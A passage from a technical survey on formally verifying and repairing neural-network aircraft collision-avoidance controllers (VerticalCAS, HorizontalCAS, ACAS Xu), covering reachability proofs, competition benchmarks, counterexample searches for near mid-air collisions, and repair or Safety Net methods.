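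All these results also assume that the pilot responds at once. To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer kept track of the last three advisories and let the pilot follow any of them. Many NMACs then became reachable, even with δ = 0. For example, if the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier advisory to climb passes above the intruder, and the system then advises a climb, but by that time the pilot may be starting the descent. Each advisory suits the aircraft's positions when it is issued, but following the advisories late keeps the aircraft close together.

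An online cost penalizing repeated reversals solved the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer modeled this cost as a rule that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse direction a second time. With this rule, they proved that VerticalCAS avoids NMACs despite the delay.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) models uncertain pilot behavior with random accelerations. It applies this model to networks based on VerticalCAS, so its guarantees concern the probability of an NMAC rather than whether one is possible.

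### How over-approximation raises false alarms

A "no" in the table means that the proof failed. VerticalCAS may still be safe at δ = 6, because the NMAC might exist only in the over-approximation.

After one second, the states from the example cell above fit within a region 13 ft high and 4 ft/s wide, but the six cells that replace this region cover 20 ft and 6 ft/s. The next step starts from that whole area, including an altitude difference of 101 ft that no state in the original cell can reach. Such errors can build up over 40 steps. At the end, a cell that runs from 95 to 105 ft counts as an NMAC even if the aircraft can only be 102 to 104 ft apart.

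The advisories cause a similar error. If a cell lies across the boundary between "climb" and "descend", the method assumes that the network could give either advisory anywhere in the cell. The method may then consider a series of reversals that the network would never produce.

Smaller cells reduce both errors, but halving the cell size in all three dimensions multiplies the number of queries by eight. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used small cells only where the aircraft are close or about to become close.

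### HorizontalCAS

Turning makes the over-approximation worse. With range and bearing as inputs, the bounds on the next state were so loose that Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates instead. Their safety proof applies only to the new networks.

The grid has 74.1 million cells and divides the intruder's relative heading into one-degree segments. Checking every cell for each of the 40 networks and five advisories required 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 hours of processor time.

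The basic proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight unless the ownship has a turn advisory. Weak turns are exactly 1.5° per second and strong turns exactly 3.5°, although the midpoint of the strong range in the table's model is 3°. Here δ widens every turn rate into a range, including the intruder's.

| Configuration | Proved safe |
|---|---|
| Ownship at 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s, δ = 0 | Yes, with at least 1,046 ft of separation |
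| The same networks with a slightly larger δ | No |
| Networks retrained to alert more readily, δ = 0.2° per second | Yes |
| Both aircraft at the same speed | No |
| Position errors of up to 5% of the range | No |

In the first configuration, the set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached 0. For the third configuration, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts and recomputed the score table, so the extra safety margin came with more frequent alerts.

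The failure at equal speeds matters to users of the published software because the released version of HorizontalCAS sets both speeds to 200 ft/s. The over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could and eventually reach an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer add that the method can never guarantee safety against an intruder at least as maneuverable as the ownship, since such an intruder could chase it.

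With position errors, the solver took about a hundred times as long, and many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right" regardless of the previous advisory. The network might therefore keep reversing until an NMAC occurred. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested a higher penalty for reversals but did not report a proof with that change.

They also tested how late the system can start to act, for instance because it was avoiding another aircraft. The intruder could start anywhere outside a circle that extends 2,000 ft behind the ownship and much farther ahead. The proof failed when the circle reached 10,000 ft ahead and succeeded when it reached 11,600 ft. At 200 ft/s, the ownship covers the difference in eight seconds.

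### An encounter as one optimization problem

The cell method doesn't distinguish false alarms from real NMACs. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) avoids false alarms by expressing the networks and the motion as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

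A ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, needs one extra variable d, which must be 0 or 1. Its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The second and fourth constraints force y to equal z when d = 1, and the first and third force y to be 0 when d = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The VerticalCAS equations of motion are already linear, so the constraints for several seconds of flight can go into a single program. Any solution to it is an encounter that breaks the property. HorizontalCAS would be harder to encode because its equations contain sines and cosines, which this method has to approximate with linear pieces.

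The pilot can choose among three accelerations each second, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths in ten seconds. Akintunde and colleagues therefore also split the problem into many smaller programs and solve them in parallel. They can stop the search as soon as one program yields a violation, which they describe as a considerable advantage in their tests on a variant of VerticalCAS.

The method is sound and complete only for a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide every problem of this kind without such a limit. The state consists of real numbers, whose digits can store a computer's memory, and a piecewise linear update can carry out the computer's next instruction. An algorithm that always determined whether the system reaches a certain state could therefore determine whether any program halts, which is impossible. Individual systems can still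 have proofs without a time limit, as the VerticalCAS result at δ = 5 shows.

### VerticalCAS in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, has a category for neural network controllers. Elena Botoeva proposed VerticalCAS for that category in 2020. The forum post *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, by ttj, describes nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, and a pilot who chooses among three accelerations every second.

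The latest results are in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. In the benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above a level intruder and descends toward it at one of four rates. The previous advisory is COC, and τ is 25 seconds. The property requires the aircraft to be more than 100 ft apart vertically after each of the next ten seconds, whatever the pilot does.

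The tools assumed that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder, so none of them checked every combination of pilot choices. These assumptions give eight instances. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which uses the same kind of bounds as α,β-CROWN, each proved three and found violations in the other five, in less than 0.4 seconds per instance. JuliaReach was run only on the four instances with the middle acceleration and gave the same verdicts. The fourth tool, immrax, has no reported results for VerticalCAS. CORA's verdicts were the same a year earlier, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

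A short calculation reproduces all eight verdicts. Suppose that the system immediately advises "do not descend" or "climb". An ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder, descends at v ft/s and accelerates upward at a ft/s² is

129 − vt + ½at²

feet above the intruder after t seconds, until it levels off. The benchmark allows upward accelerations of g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. The table gives the smallest separation at any whole second.

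| Initial descent | With g/3 | With 7g/24 (middle) | Verdict | With g/4 (worst) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 111.5 ft | 108.8 ft | Proved | 106.1 ft | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | 105.5 ft | 102.8 ft | Proved | 97.7 ft | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | 99.5 ft | 94.8 ft | Violated | 88.7 ft | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | 91.8 ft | 85.8 ft | Violated | 79.4 ft | Violated |

At the two fastest descents, even the strongest response cannot keep the aircraft 100 ft apart, so four of the five violations would occur with any network. The fifth, at 22.5 ft/s, is avoidable because the benchmark assumes that pilots always respond to "strengthen climb" by accelerating at g/3.

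None of the five violations is an NMAC. After ten seconds, τ is still 15 seconds, so the aircraft remain well separated horizontally. The benchmark is a useful test of switching between networks, which CORA and JuliaReach could handle only with custom code, but its violations provide little evidence about the safety of VerticalCAS.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a proof about the aircraft's motion instead of tracking states forward in time. In earlier work on ACAS X without neural networks, Jeannin and colleagues specified which advisories are safe in which states and proved that a system that issues only those advisories avoids NMACs. They wrote the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuous motion.

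Such a proof relies on an invariant, a condition that rules out an NMAC and stays true whenever the system issues a permitted advisory. If the invariant is true at the start, it stays true throughout the encounter, so the proof covers encounters of any length.

A simplified example shows what the rule for permitted advisories might look like. Suppose that both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and that the pilot responds to DES1500 by accelerating downward at g/4. The ownship takes 3.1 seconds to reach a descent rate of 25 ft/s and loses 39 ft in that time. It loses the remaining 61 ft of the required 100 ft in another 2.4 seconds. DES1500 is therefore safe in this state if τ is at least 5.6 seconds.

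To transfer the guarantee to a network, Teuber and colleagues use a solver to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network gives a forbidden advisory. If no such state exists, the network always stays within the rules that Jeannin and colleagues proved safe. Like the ten ACAS Xu properties, this condition applies to single outputs, but unlike them it implies a safe encounter, because it comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion.

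The altitude lost while accelerating depends on the square of the time, but solvers such as nnenum accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to nnenum. A counterexample from nnenum may lie in the gap between the curve and the lines. The network is linear in a small region around that point, so a second solver can check the region against the exact curve. N³V also groups the queries by input region, which reduced a possible 39 trillion combinations to about 19,000 queries.

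The networks in this study have six hidden layers of 45 units each. The analysis covers level intruders up to 8,000 ft above or below, ownship vertical rates up to 100 ft/s, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Regions with counterexamples | First one found after | Whole analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DND | Safe | None | – | 17 min |
| DNC | Safe | None | – | 21 min |
| SDES2500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min | 220 min |
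| SDES1500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min | 243 min |
| SCL2500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min | 267 min |
| SCL1500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min | 293 min |
| CL1500 | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min | 311 min |
| DES1500 | Unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min | 327 min |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, then to descend at the same rate. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later, although the ownship could have avoided it. For the "do not climb" (DNC) advisory, the straight lines alone produced false counterexamples that only the exact check could rule out.

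The two "safe" verdicts do not make the whole system safe. If the DNC network advises a descent, the DES1500 network selects the next advisory, and that network has counterexamples. Like Jeannin and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues leave out "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gave this advisory could still pass.

These results may seem to contradict the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, but the two studies tested different networks under different conditions.

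| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 25 units | 6 of 45 units |
| States examined | Those reachable from the start of an encounter, plus over-approximation | All states in the given range that satisfy the invariant |
| "Clear of conflict" | Included, with limited acceleration | Left out |
| When a proof fails | The NMAC may be a false alarm | The tool lists the exact regions with forbidden advisories |

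The second row may explain part of the difference. A counterexample from N³V can start in a state that the system's earlier advisories would have prevented in a real encounter. The cell method excludes such states unless its over-approximation includes them. Running both methods on the same networks would show how many of the counterexamples can occur in real encounters.

The proofs in both studies also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the DNC and DND networks as well.

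## Closed-loop tests of the ACAS Xu networks

An aircraft that follows the 45 ACAS Xu networks can fly into a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found such encounters in 2022. Earlier studies, including one that they co-wrote, had proved the networks safe only in selected encounters, which covered a small part of the situations the networks are meant to handle.

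### Why these networks are hard to analyze in flight

Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 hours of processor time for HorizontalCAS, where both aircraft have fixed speeds. The ACAS Xu networks take both speeds as inputs. Dividing each speed range into only ten segments would multiply the 74.1 million cells used for HorizontalCAS by a hundred, and each query would involve a larger network.

Turning also makes the over-approximation looser, as it did for HorizontalCAS, because a box of possible states becomes a curved region after a second of turning. The networks' inputs add to the difficulty, since calculating the intruder's distance and bearing from the aircraft's coordinates involves square roots and inverse tangents.

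Each advisory also determines which network runs next. When a set of states can lead to two advisories, the analysis must follow both. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give an example in which this happens at every step. A program that doesn't record which advisory belongs to which set has to try every combination, and reaches 781,250 sets by the tenth step. Keeping each set paired with its advisory reduces this to 512.

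### Proofs for selected encounters

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies an ownship that first detects an intruder 8,000 ft away. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so τ stays at zero and only five of the 45 networks are needed, one for each previous advisory. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The intruder flies straight, but it can enter the 8,000 ft circle around the ownship at any point and in any direction.

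They divided these starting states into 198,764 boxes and followed each for up to 20 seconds, splitting a box when the proof failed. After about 12 days on a 24-core server, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was only about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The remaining states may also be safe, but the analysis did not prove it.

Their method covers all of each second, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer checked only separate moments. At high speed, an intruder could enter and leave the NMAC zone between two checks one second apart. In a head-on encounter at 700 and 600 ft/s, for example, it crosses the zone's full 1,000 ft width in 0.77 seconds.

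Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead chose ten encounters in which the aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude.

| Encounter | Intruder starts | Ownship, ft/s | Intruder, ft/s | Distance, ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | Directly left | 954.6 | 1,050 | 43,736 |
| Intruder tail chase | Behind | 462.6 | 900 | 43,736 |
| Right gaining | Behind, right | 100 | 200 | 43,736 |
| Left gaining | Behind, left | 204.9 | 600 | 43,736 |
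| Left closing | Ahead, left | 362.3 | 300 | 43,736 |
| Right abeam | Directly right | 609.3 | 750 | 43,736 |
| Right isosceles | Ahead, right | 1,145.9 | 1,145 | 87,472 |
| Right closing | Ahead, right | 636.2 | 450 | 43,736 |
| Ownship tail chase | Ahead | 497.4 | 60 | 43,736 |
| Head-on | Ahead | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |

The starting speeds and headings are exact, but the ownship's starting position can vary by up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forward or back. The networks issue an advisory every two seconds. NNV and nnenum, two tools that use star sets, each proved that the ownship avoids a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in all ten encounters.

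The conference version, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, shows that in 2021 NNV could handle a position uncertainty of only 100 ft in each direction, with the analysis starting shortly before the first turn. In the intruder tail chase, NNV ran out of memory unless the uncertainty was limited to one direction. For the journal version, the team divided the larger starting area into parts and ran NNV on each.

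NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter, about 820 times as long as nnenum's average of 172 seconds, although the paper's conclusion gives the difference as about four orders of magnitude. NNV's result is also stronger because it encloses the aircraft's curved motion, while nnenum approximates that motion with linear equations fitted to simulations, and the paper gives no bound on the approximation error.

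The two tools simulated the intruder tail chase from the same starting points, but the ownship's sideways position differed by 243 ft on average and by as much as 1,100 ft. At one step, the tools had produced different advisories, probably because of small numerical differences near the boundary between the two advisories. The ownship still stayed well clear of the intruder in both sets of simulations.

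Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that star sets verified the whole region in cases where Clavière and colleagues' method verified only 75%, but the two methods were tested on different regions. Clavière and colleagues allowed many headings at a distance of 8,000 ft, while each of the ten encounters tested with star sets has a single heading and starts at least 43,736 ft away.

### Working backward from a collision

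Bak and Tran aimed to cover every speed and direction, which they made manageable by rounding the state before it reaches the network. With a position step of 500 ft, for example, any position between 20,000 and 20,500 ft counts as 20,250 ft. They rounded speeds and headings similarly. All states that round to the same values get the same advisory, so the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table. Finding each advisory takes one run of the network and no solver.

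They also described velocity by its x and y components instead of a speed and a heading. If the ownship is at (x, y) with velocity (p, q) and turns at u radians per second, then one second later it is at

x′ = x + p · sin(u)/u − q · (1 − cos(u))/u,

y′ = y + p · (1 − cos(u))/u + q · sin(u)/u.

For straight flight, these become x + p and y + q. There are only five turn rates, so the terms in u are constants for each advisory and the equations are linear. A program can reverse them exactly to find where the ownship was one second earlier.

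The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of NMAC states and the advisory that the ownship has just followed, such as "strong right".
2. Reverse one second of that turn and of the intruder's straight flight.
3. Run the networks on the earlier states. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so try all five possibilities. Keep only the states in which the network advises "strong right".
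4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is beyond the networks' range.

If no states are left, the rounded system can't reach that set of NMACs. If the program traces some states back beyond the networks' range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.

Working backward suits this problem because there are few places to start. Four squares with 500 ft sides cover the NMAC zone, while an intruder can enter the networks' range anywhere on a circle more than 70 miles around. A forward analysis would also have to follow the many encounters that end safely. In the first attempt, the search had

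4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

starting sets. The factors count positions, ownship speeds, intruder speeds, headings and previous advisories, and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or τ is counting down.

Rounding could create an NMAC that the original networks would avoid, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter with the original networks. If the replay was safe, they halved a rounding step and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either finds a real NMAC or proves the rounded system safe, though such a safety proof would not cover the original networks.

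The tests favored the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory at once and turns at exactly the right rate, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, the search usually found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) for the original networks in less than a minute.

### How the advisories caused one collision

In the most troubling case, the aircraft would have passed each other safely without any advice. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots), and the intruder approaches at the same altitude from behind and to the left at 1,100 ft/s. The last column, calculated from the recorded positions, shows how close the intruder would come if the ownship flew straight from that moment on.

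| Time | Distance | Advisory | Closest approach if the ownship flew straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | Clear of conflict | 4,260 ft |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | Weak right, for the first time | 4,260 ft |
| 18 s | 43,699 ft | Weak right | 2,650 ft |
| 29 s | 32,849 ft | Weak right | 1,400 ft |
| 39 s | 22,887 ft | Weak right | 650 ft |
| 49 s | 12,754 ft | Weak right | 260 ft |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | Strong right | 170 ft |
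| 61 s | 254 ft | NMAC | – |

The intruder would have crossed behind the ownship and passed on its right. But the ownship turned right by a total of 88.5°, which took it into the intruder's path. From 43 seconds on, flying straight would no longer have prevented the NMAC.

### Which encounters fail

Bak and Tran describe four NMACs in detail and don't give a total.

| Ownship, ft/s | Intruder, ft/s | Final separation | What happens |
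|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | The ownship turns into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but still meets it |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 ft | The ownship keeps turning right as the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| 111 | 390 | 471 ft | The advisory changes from weak left to strong right 16 seconds before the end |

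In the encounter at 140 ft/s, the main problem seems to be the turns the networks advised, rather than their range. They advised mostly weak right turns, which brought the ownship to the same place as the intruder. Bak and Tran suggest extending the networks' range so that the turn can begin earlier. Under their own motion model, however, a steady strong left turn from the moment the intruder came into range would have kept the aircraft about 6,500 ft apart, and a steady strong right turn would have kept them about 4,000 ft apart.

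In three of the four encounters, the intruder flies faster than 600 knots (1,013 ft/s), the maximum that the ACAS Xu standard covers. In the fourth, shown in the last row, a 66-knot ownship meets a 231-knot intruder. This case is the most relevant to real traffic because those are ordinary speeds for a small drone and a turboprop.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system avoids NMACs when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Nearly all of this speed range is above the standard's limit of 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s). They found the NMAC in the third row of the table at 964 ft/s, just below the range.

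The rounded system was also safe at the speeds in Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Proving this took 60.6 seconds, or about two hours of processor time if all 128 processors were busy. That is still about a hundredth of the 227 hours for HorizontalCAS, although the ACAS Xu networks are larger.

### Network, table or assumptions

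The model has no sensor noise or slow responses, so neither can explain these NMACs. But it also leaves out parts of ACAS X that might have prevented some of them. In particular, it uses the networks' scores without ACAS X's online costs.

Bak and Tran conclude that "the system itself was unsafe", which is right for the networks they tested. It is harder to say whether the fault began in the networks or in the score table, because Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the table.

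A table can itself contain unsafe advice. Dynamic programming minimizes the average cost, so the resulting table may allow a rare NMAC in order to avoid many unnecessary alerts. In work on vertical advisories, Teuber and colleagues note that an earlier analysis found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. The long right turn in the timeline could also come from the table. Two seconds after the turn began, the projected miss distance fell below 4,000 ft, the threshold under which one version of the ACAS Xu table penalizes a return to "clear of conflict". If the table behind these networks had that penalty, it would have made the system less likely to end the turn.

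The encounter at 111 ft/s suggests more strongly that the network is at fault. The advisory reverses just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −179° to 179°, and Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input probably caused the NMAC. However, the intruder also crosses from right to left behind the ownship at that moment. Mirror-image encounters call for mirror-image turns, so the table might change its advisory there too.

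Running the four encounters with the original table would help settle the question. The backward search could also be applied directly to the table, since it requires only the advisory the system gives in each state. Until someone does this, the result applies to the published prototype networks and not to ACAS Xu as standardized.

### Why simulations can still look good

Julian and colleagues found that the networks and the table had almost the same NMAC rate, about 1.5 per 10,000 simulated encounters. The encounters came from models of real aircraft behavior and included sensor noise. This average can stay low even if the networks cause some NMACs, as long as they prevent many more.

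In their own simulations, Bak and Tran drew starting positions, headings and speeds evenly from the full ranges and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17 NMACs. If neither aircraft turned, each batch would contain about 3,900, because at their starting distance roughly 0.26% of intruders are on course to pass within 500 ft. The networks therefore prevent more than 99% of these NMACs but cause a few others.

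Random simulation is a poor way to find the remaining cases. *Reluplex* stated in 2017 that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faulty behavior. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran's simulations found an average of only 0.07 NMACs per batch. They also missed NMACs at more unusual speeds. At the same altitude, every NMAC they found had an intruder flying at 927 ft/s or more, while the backward search found one at 390 ft/s.

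### A benchmark for later tools

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into eight tests of increasing difficulty. Each test fixes some variables and varies the others. The basic version keeps the favorable assumptions of no sensor noise, no delay and an intruder that flies straight. They ran a million random simulations of each test at the same altitude, then repeated them with an intruder that turns steadily at one of the four turn rates.

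| Test | What varies | NMACs, straight intruder | NMACs, turning intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder's position | 0.2333% | 0–1.0607% |
| T2 | Both speeds | 0.5963% | 0.1924–0.9920% |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 0.2258% | 0.4785–2.1898% |
| T4 | Position and heading | 0.0687% | 0.1725–0.4414% |
| T5 | Position and intruder's speed | 0.0258% | 0.1038–0.2597% |
| T6 | Both speeds and heading | 0.0022% | 0.1064–0.1680% |
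| T7 | Position and both speeds | 0.0004% | 0.0001–0.0940% |
| T8 | All of these | 0.0008% | 0.0411–0.0599% |

The paper's captions describe these figures as collisions per million simulations, but its column headings label them as percentages. Only percentages make sense, since a million simulations can't contain 0.2333 of a collision. The 0.0008% for T8 is also close to the rate Bak and Tran found.

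The rate in T1 is surprisingly high. If the starting positions are spread evenly around the ownship, then with no avoidance about 0.26% of these encounters would end in an NMAC, so the networks barely help. The ownship in T1 flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s, much like the speeds in two of the encounters that Bak and Tran described. In T8, where all the variables change, an NMAC is 50 to 75 times more likely when the intruder turns than when it flies straight.

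Harder versions add position errors of 100 ft, slightly inaccurate turns or delays of up to a quarter of a second. Another version replaces the simple motion model with a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. Sheikhi and Bak thought the tools of 2023 could not fully verify T8. They did not consider rounding a general solution, because it changes the controller and may not work for networks with more inputs.

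Bak has continued to develop the rounding method for systems with few inputs. In *CAREER*, Bak (2024) describes a project, begun in August 2023, to represent irregular sets of states with decision diagrams. The project's poster shows two of the unsafe ACAS Xu encounters. Other researchers still use the networks to study single outputs, as Li and colleagues did with property 2 in 2026. Neither Bak's project summary nor the 2023 benchmark proposal includes retrained networks that avoid the known NMACs.

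## Repairing networks, or storing their errors in a table

When a solver finds a faulty advisory, engineers can change the network's weights, or they can keep the network and override it wherever it is wrong. Changing the weights takes no extra memory, but each weight affects many encounters, so correcting one error can cause others. Overriding leaves the correct advisories unchanged, but storing the corrections takes memory, and the reason for using a network was to save memory.

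### Training against the properties

Ordinary training compares the network with the score table only at grid points. ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), a method from 2020, adds a term to the loss that measures how far a verifier's bounds are from proving the required properties.

A variant of the toy network shows how this works:

y = w · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with x between −1 and 1.

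The weight w starts at 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2w, which is initially 1.2 too high. Training can lower w to 0.4, where the limit falls to 0.8 and proves the property, but w = 0.8 would have been enough. If ART splits the range at x = 0, the upper limit on each half is w, so training can stop at w = 0.8. ART keeps splitting the input region during training because loose bounds would force it to change the network more than necessary.

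*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) tested ART on the ACAS Xu networks and reports that 36 of the 45 violated a property before training and none did afterward. Accuracy fell by nearly 6 percentage points, to about 94%, and it fell just as much for the nine networks that had no violations to begin with. These figures imply a starting accuracy of almost 100%, so the study presumably treated the original networks' advice as correct. Some of the changed advisories may then be improvements, but the accuracy measurement doesn't distinguish them from new errors.

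The study's own method leaves the network unchanged and adds a layer after the output. If the scores violate a property that applies to the current input, this layer reorders them; otherwise it keeps the original advisory.

### Repairing a finished network

*SpecRepair* (2021) searches for counterexamples, penalizes them in the loss, retrains the network and searches again. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this kind of repair to property 2 on 34 ACAS Xu networks. Because the original training data are not public, it uses the old network's scores at random inputs as targets, so the repair also tends to preserve the old network's other errors. Property 2 is also a doubtful target, because if the score table itself violates it, the repair moves the network away from the table.

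Retraining a network may not correct its errors. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) instead calculate the smallest change to one layer that corrects a given set of inputs.

A network with a single unit shows why this is difficult. Suppose the network computes y = ReLU(x − 1), so it outputs 2 at x = 3, and the repaired network must output at most 1.4 there. Reducing the weight on x from 1 to 0.8 is enough, since 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, but it also moves the point where the ReLU switches on from x = 1 to x = 1.25. In a deep network, changing an early weight can switch many ReLUs on or off, so the output does not change in proportion to the weight.

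Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. The original copy determines which ReLUs are on. The other copy follows those settings and calculates the output, and the repair changes only this copy. In the example, the unit now stays on for every x above 1. If the repair adds Δ to the weight and ε to the offset, the output at x = 3 is

2 + 3Δ + ε.

This is linear in Δ and ε, so a linear program can find the smallest total change, which is Δ = −0.2 and ε = 0. But the repaired function can jump, as it does here from 0 just below x = 1 to about −0.2 just above it.

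The method also works for infinitely many inputs. Within a region where no ReLU switches, the output is linear, so a linear condition that holds at every corner of the region also holds everywhere inside it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, which requires "weak left" or "clear of conflict". A linear program can't express "or", so at each corner of a linear region they required whichever of the two already scored better. They couldn't compute these regions in all five dimensions, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network by training it further on the faulty inputs.

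| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations corrected on other slices, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |
| Correct advisories made wrong, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | 78 minutes, then stopped |

Provable repair did far less damage, but the repaired network still violates property 8 at 290 of the known counterexamples. The proof covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in a five-dimensional region. The test for damage apparently used points from the same region, so it did not measure the effect on other encounters. The repair could have affected those too, because it changed the last layer, which the network uses for every encounter.

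*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents a method meant to limit such side effects. For each faulty linear region, it adds a patch that has almost no effect outside that region. The paper compares this method with the two-copy method on a HorizontalCAS network, which has three inputs instead of five. Both methods corrected all the faulty regions they were given.

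Repair is harder than verification in general. A verifier searches for one input that breaks a property, whereas repair requires finding one set of weights that satisfies the property on every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers repairs that may change only a limited number of weights. When the new weights come from a finite list, it places the problem in a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger, and conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

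Newer work also repairs controllers that act repeatedly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) includes a test on a docking task. A comparable repair of the ACAS Xu networks would have to remove the known encounters that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Repairing the networks to satisfy the ten properties would not do this, because none of the properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision.

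### Storing the failures box by box

A Safety Net uses the score table as its specification, so nobody has to write a list of properties. Engineers find the states where the network differs from the table in advance and store the table's advice for them. In flight, a check module looks up whether the current state is stored. If it is, the system uses the stored advice, and otherwise it runs the network.

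Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, applied this idea to the horizontal advisories of ACAS Xu. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring grid points. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" everywhere in the box. If some corners give "strong left" and others "weak left", the network may give either. A box that fails this test goes into the Safety Net.

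The study covered only τ = 0, with the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s. That left three dimensions and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast solver that uses linear bounds, took about 15 minutes per set of networks. Reluplex and Planet then needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes DeepPoly could not settle. These boxes were mostly where the table advises a turn and the scores are close.

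Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% of the time (layers of equal width) and 95.8% of the time (layers that narrow toward the output). Easy states again raise the averages. The table gives "clear of conflict" in 95% of states beyond 10,000 ft but in 15% below 5,000 ft, and the networks agreed with it less often at short range.

The published sizes of these networks look far too large. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 MB for the equal-width design and 218 MB for the narrowing one. But the equal-width design has six hidden layers of 50 units, like the benchmark networks, so each network has 13,305 parameters and takes up 53 kB. About 2,300 of them would fit in 122 MB. Damour and colleagues also give 150 MB for the 45 published networks, which take up 2.4 MB. Pagetti, one of the study's authors, gives 3 MB for the networks in slides from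 2023. The networks in the 2021 study therefore probably took up a few megabytes.

The size of the stored part is also uncertain. The 2021 paper's text gives 974 kB for the published networks and about 4 kB for each of two new designs, while Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB. These sizes are small partly because the study fixed both speeds. Including all speeds would give about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. Boniol and colleagues cite a later thesis by Arthur Clavière, in which the networks and Safety Net together take about 65 MB with one of the table's parameters fixed.

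### Choosing a network that leaves few errors

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for all of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and released the code. They ran each network at every grid point and stored the points where its advisory was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes. A more accurate network leaves fewer errors to store but may itself take up more space, so they compared many designs.

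| Design choice | Options | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU | ReLU |
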